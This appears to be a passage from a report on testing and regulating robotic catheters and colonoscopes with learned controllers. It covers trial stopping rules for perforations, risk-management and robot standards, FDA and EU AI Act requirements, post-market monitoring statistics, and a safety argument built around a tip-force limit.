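A first trial in people can cover just part of a procedure. For catheter robots, Yang and colleagues propose automating the hardest subtasks first, which in clot removal means steering through the vessels. The software would propose a plan, a clinician would approve it, and the robot would carry it out under close supervision and pause if it detected a fault. They also want local staff to learn how and when to intervene. A colonoscopy trial could similarly let the controller steer through one stretch of bowel while the doctor did the rest.

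The trial needs a rule, written before the first patient enrolls, for when injuries should stop it. Here is how two simple rules would perform in a trial of 500 patients.

| True perforation rate | Chance of stopping if the rule is one perforation | Chance of stopping if the rule is two |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 39% | 9% |
| 0.5% | 92% | 71% |
| 1% | 99% | 96% |

Stopping for good after one perforation would end more than a third of trials of a robot that meets the perforation limit. Stopping only after a second would let a robot with a 1% perforation rate treat 200 patients on average before the trial ended. A reasonable compromise is to pause after one perforation until independent doctors have reviewed it, and to stop after two. The plan should also include warning signs that appear sooner, such as tip forces above the force limit.

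A supervising doctor makes the perforation count harder to interpret. If the doctor takes over whenever the tip presses into a bend, a trial without perforations shows that the doctor and robot are safe together, but gives little evidence about the controller alone. Researchers should report every takeover with the force at that moment, and replay each one in a simulator to estimate what the controller would have done next.

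### The risk file and the robot standard

ISO 14971, the international standard on risk management for medical devices, already gives manufacturers a framework for this reasoning. It defines risk as the combination of the probability of a harm and its severity. The manufacturer lists the hazards, estimates and evaluates each risk, reduces it, judges the remaining risk and keeps collecting information after release. The 2019 edition illustrates how to split the probability of harm into the chance that a dangerous situation arises and the chance that it then leads to injury. For a colonoscope, those are the chance that the force on the colon wall gets too high and the chance that the wall then tears.

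ISO 14971 lets manufacturers set their own criteria for acceptable risk, so a risk management file can follow the standard and still contain a lax limit. The standard is stricter about the order in which manufacturers should reduce risk, with safer design first, protective measures next, and warnings and training last. A drive that slips before it can push the tube too hard is a safer design, since no policy can override it. A software filter is a protective measure. An instruction for the doctor to watch for excessive force is the weakest option.

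IEC 80601-2-77 is the particular standard for robotically assisted surgical equipment. It covers basic safety (protection from direct physical hazards) and essential performance (functions whose failure would create an unacceptable risk). A force limit at the tip would be an obvious candidate for essential performance. The first edition, IEC (2019), is still current, with an amendment, IEC (2023), from November 2023. A draft revision, IEC (2026), is open for comment.

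The draft requires equipment that also falls within another particular standard to meet both. A robotic colonoscope within the draft's scope would therefore also need to meet IEC 60601-2-18 for endoscopic equipment, and one with an electric knife would also need to meet IEC 60601-2-2. Manufacturers starting a long development programme should keep track of the revision, because they may have to test against the new edition.

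### US review and planned changes

American reviewers have little experience with learned software in endoscopy. Of the 882 AI devices that the FDA had cleared by mid-2024, Al Zaabi and colleagues count 13 for the digestive tract, and their examples detect polyps rather than steer an endoscope.

The FDA set out its general expectations for AI-enabled device software in a January 2025 draft. Al-Faruque (2025) reports in *FDA issues draft guidance on developing and managing AI-enabled devices* that the FDA asks manufacturers to manage risk, data and the user interface over the product's whole life, and gives examples of what to submit. An FDA agenda puts the final version on the agency's lower-priority B-list. The September 2026 document on surgical robots is also a draft, so a developer has to plan with two documents that could change.

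The rules for updates are more developed. A learned policy will probably need retraining after release, and a manufacturer can ask the FDA to approve a predetermined change control plan along with the device. The FDA finalized its guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), in August 2025. Brown and Szewczyk (2025), in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, explain that it applies to all three main routes to market and lets manufacturers make the changes in the plan without a new submission for each one. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* adds that an approved device must remain safe and effective after the change, and that the guidance is not binding.

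For a colonoscope, such a plan could cover retraining on more colons, provided the new network passes the same verification and the same tests on patients it hasn't seen. It should not cover a higher force limit, because that changes the safety claim.

Retraining also weakens the statistical evidence. Three thousand clean examinations are evidence only about the network that performed them, and the tissue-retraction study showed how much violation rates can vary between differently trained policies. The manufacturer can't repeat a human trial for every update, though it can rerun simulated tests overnight. One option is to run the old and new networks on the same recorded examinations and reject the update if the new one would have pushed harder. A dangerous network can still look safe on recordings, as the lunging endoscope showed, so the robot needs closer supervision with its first patients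 after an update.

### European law

In Europe, a robotic colonoscope must meet the Medical Device Regulation, and its learned controller will probably also have to meet the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems. In December 2025, the European Commission proposed exempting medical devices from most of the AI Act. According to the law firm Gleiss Lutz, Parliament and the Council rejected the proposal on May 7, 2026. The final text, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), removes only machinery from the products to which the AI Act applies in full, and postpones the obligations for the rest.

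| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| July 27, 2026 | The amended AI Act entered into force |
| August 1, 2027 | Deadline for Commission guidelines on combining the AI Act with product law |
| August 2, 2027 | Deadline for Commission acts that limit AI Act duties where product law already gives equal protection |
| September 2, 2027 | Deadline for guidance on monitoring plans, with a voluntary template |
| August 2, 2028 | High-risk duties start to apply to AI in medical devices |

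Under the amended definition, a part of the controller is a safety component if its purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to health, or if its failure would endanger people. A learned safety filter meets the first condition. A steering policy meets the second because its failure can tear the bowel, even though it might look like mere automation, which the regulation's preamble excludes from safety functions. The whole device can also count as the AI system.

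A grace period could discourage improvements. If a manufacturer has lawfully sold at least one unit of a model before August 2, 2028, it may keep selling that model without meeting the new duties as long as the design doesn't change significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030 in any case, which may affect public hospitals. If retraining counts as a significant change, a manufacturer would have a reason to keep an older, less safe policy. The Commission could avoid this by clarifying that an update made only to reduce injuries doesn't end the grace period.

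The Medical Device Regulation is also under revision. The European Parliament (2025) describes the Commission's proposal of December 16, 2025 as an attempt to reduce the regulatory burden on manufacturers. Calea Europeană's *PE sprijină stimularea inovării și dezvoltarea de noi dispozitive medicale* reports that Parliament's health committee adopted its position on December 3, 2026, by 28 votes to 3 with 6 abstentions. The full Parliament is due to vote between December 14 and 17, before negotiations with the Council.

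The committee wants to remove duplicate requirements for AI devices and let the Commission write rules tailored to them. It would also exempt some updates from a complete new assessment. The reform could let manufacturers use published studies that haven't been peer reviewed as clinical data. The TÜV-Verband, a German association of testing companies, warns that exemptions from the AI Act and fewer independent checks could create new risks for patients. Its members sell these checks, so it has an interest in the outcome. But the concern about evidence is fair for a learned controller, since studies in this field have published safety formulas that don't match their own results.

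### Monitoring after release

Only routine use will produce enough examinations to measure a rate near 1 in 1,000. The robot should record tip force, every filter correction, every takeover and the software version. Hospitals also need to contact patients a few days after the examination to catch delayed perforations, which the robot's log won't contain.

Suppose the acceptable perforation rate is 0.1% and a manufacturer raises an alarm if 10,000 examinations lead to 16 or more perforations. If the robot's true rate is exactly 0.1%, the chance of a false alarm is about 5%. If an update has doubled the rate to 0.2%, the chance of an alarm is 84%, but by then about ten more patients than expected have a perforated bowel.

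The manufacturer can detect a change sooner by counting more frequent events. If the filter normally intervenes in 1 examination out of 100, the manufacturer could use the same threshold of 16 to detect a doubling after 1,000 examinations instead of 10,000. Interventions may also rise for harmless reasons, for example if a new hospital treats more patients with difficult colons. They are therefore a useful alarm only if the manufacturer compares similar patients and then investigates the cause of any rise.

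Researchers can also use force records from routine use to improve the force limit. Once hospitals have recorded enough perforations between them, researchers can compare the peak forces in those examinations with the peak forces in similar patients who were unharmed. The limit is wrong if most perforations happened below it.

### A safety argument for one claim

No test can establish the claim "the tip will not perforate the colon wall", so the manufacturer has to narrow it. Evidence could support the claim "in adults who come for screening, this robot with this software version perforates the colon wall with its tip in at most 1 of 1,000 examinations".

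| Link | What the manufacturer has to show | What could break it |
|---|---|---|
| Constraint (**weakest link**) | Tip forces below the limit almost never tear a human colon | Weak or diseased tissue, or a limit taken from another instrument |
| Training | The policy learned to stay below the limit in varied colons | Simulated tissue that behaves unlike real bowel |
| Verification | For specified images, the policy never turns towards a nearby wall | Images outside the checked ranges, or fluid that looks like a wall |
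| Filter | No command that would exceed the limit reaches the motors | A sensor that reads low, delay, or friction in the tube |
| Tests | The force stayed below the limit in enough different patients | Repeated runs on a few easy anatomies |
| Monitoring | The perforation rate stays below 0.1% in routine use | Late perforations that nobody reports, or an update that resets the evidence |

Training is the weakest evidence for a safety claim. A well-trained policy needs fewer corrections from the filter and completes more examinations, but a reviewer does not need to trust the training if the later checks are good enough.

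The failure rates of the policy and the filter can be multiplied only if the two fail independently. Suppose the policy commands too much force in 1 examination out of 100, and the filter misses 1 in 100 of those commands. With independent failures, the robot would exceed the force limit in 1 examination out of 10,000. But if both rely on the same force sensor, and it reads so low in 1 examination out of 2,000 that neither reacts, the combined rate is about 6 in 10,000, which exceeds the 0.05% set aside for excessive force. A second, independent estimate of force, for example from motor load, would lower this rate more than a better policy would.

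The constraint is still the least supported part of the safety claim, because none of the studies described earlier derived a limit from tearing human colon with a colonoscope tip. If the limit is too high, a verified policy, a reliable filter and 7,400 patients treated without exceeding it would not show that patients are safe from perforation. Only monitoring would reveal the mistake, after patients had been injured.

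In the most useful experiment, researchers would press the robot's actual tip into fresh human colon removed during surgery, at the speeds the robot uses, and record the force at which damage first shows under a microscope and the force at which the wall tears. This requires no learned controller. They would need specimens from the caecum and from bowel with diverticula or inflammation, and fewer tests in living pigs to see how much excised tissue differs from living tissue. Manufacturers of similar instruments could share the cost and the data.

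The results may show that getting past a sharp bend takes more force than the weakest colons can bear. In that case, training could not produce a controller that is both safe and useful for those patients, and the engineers would have to change the tip or the way the robot moves.
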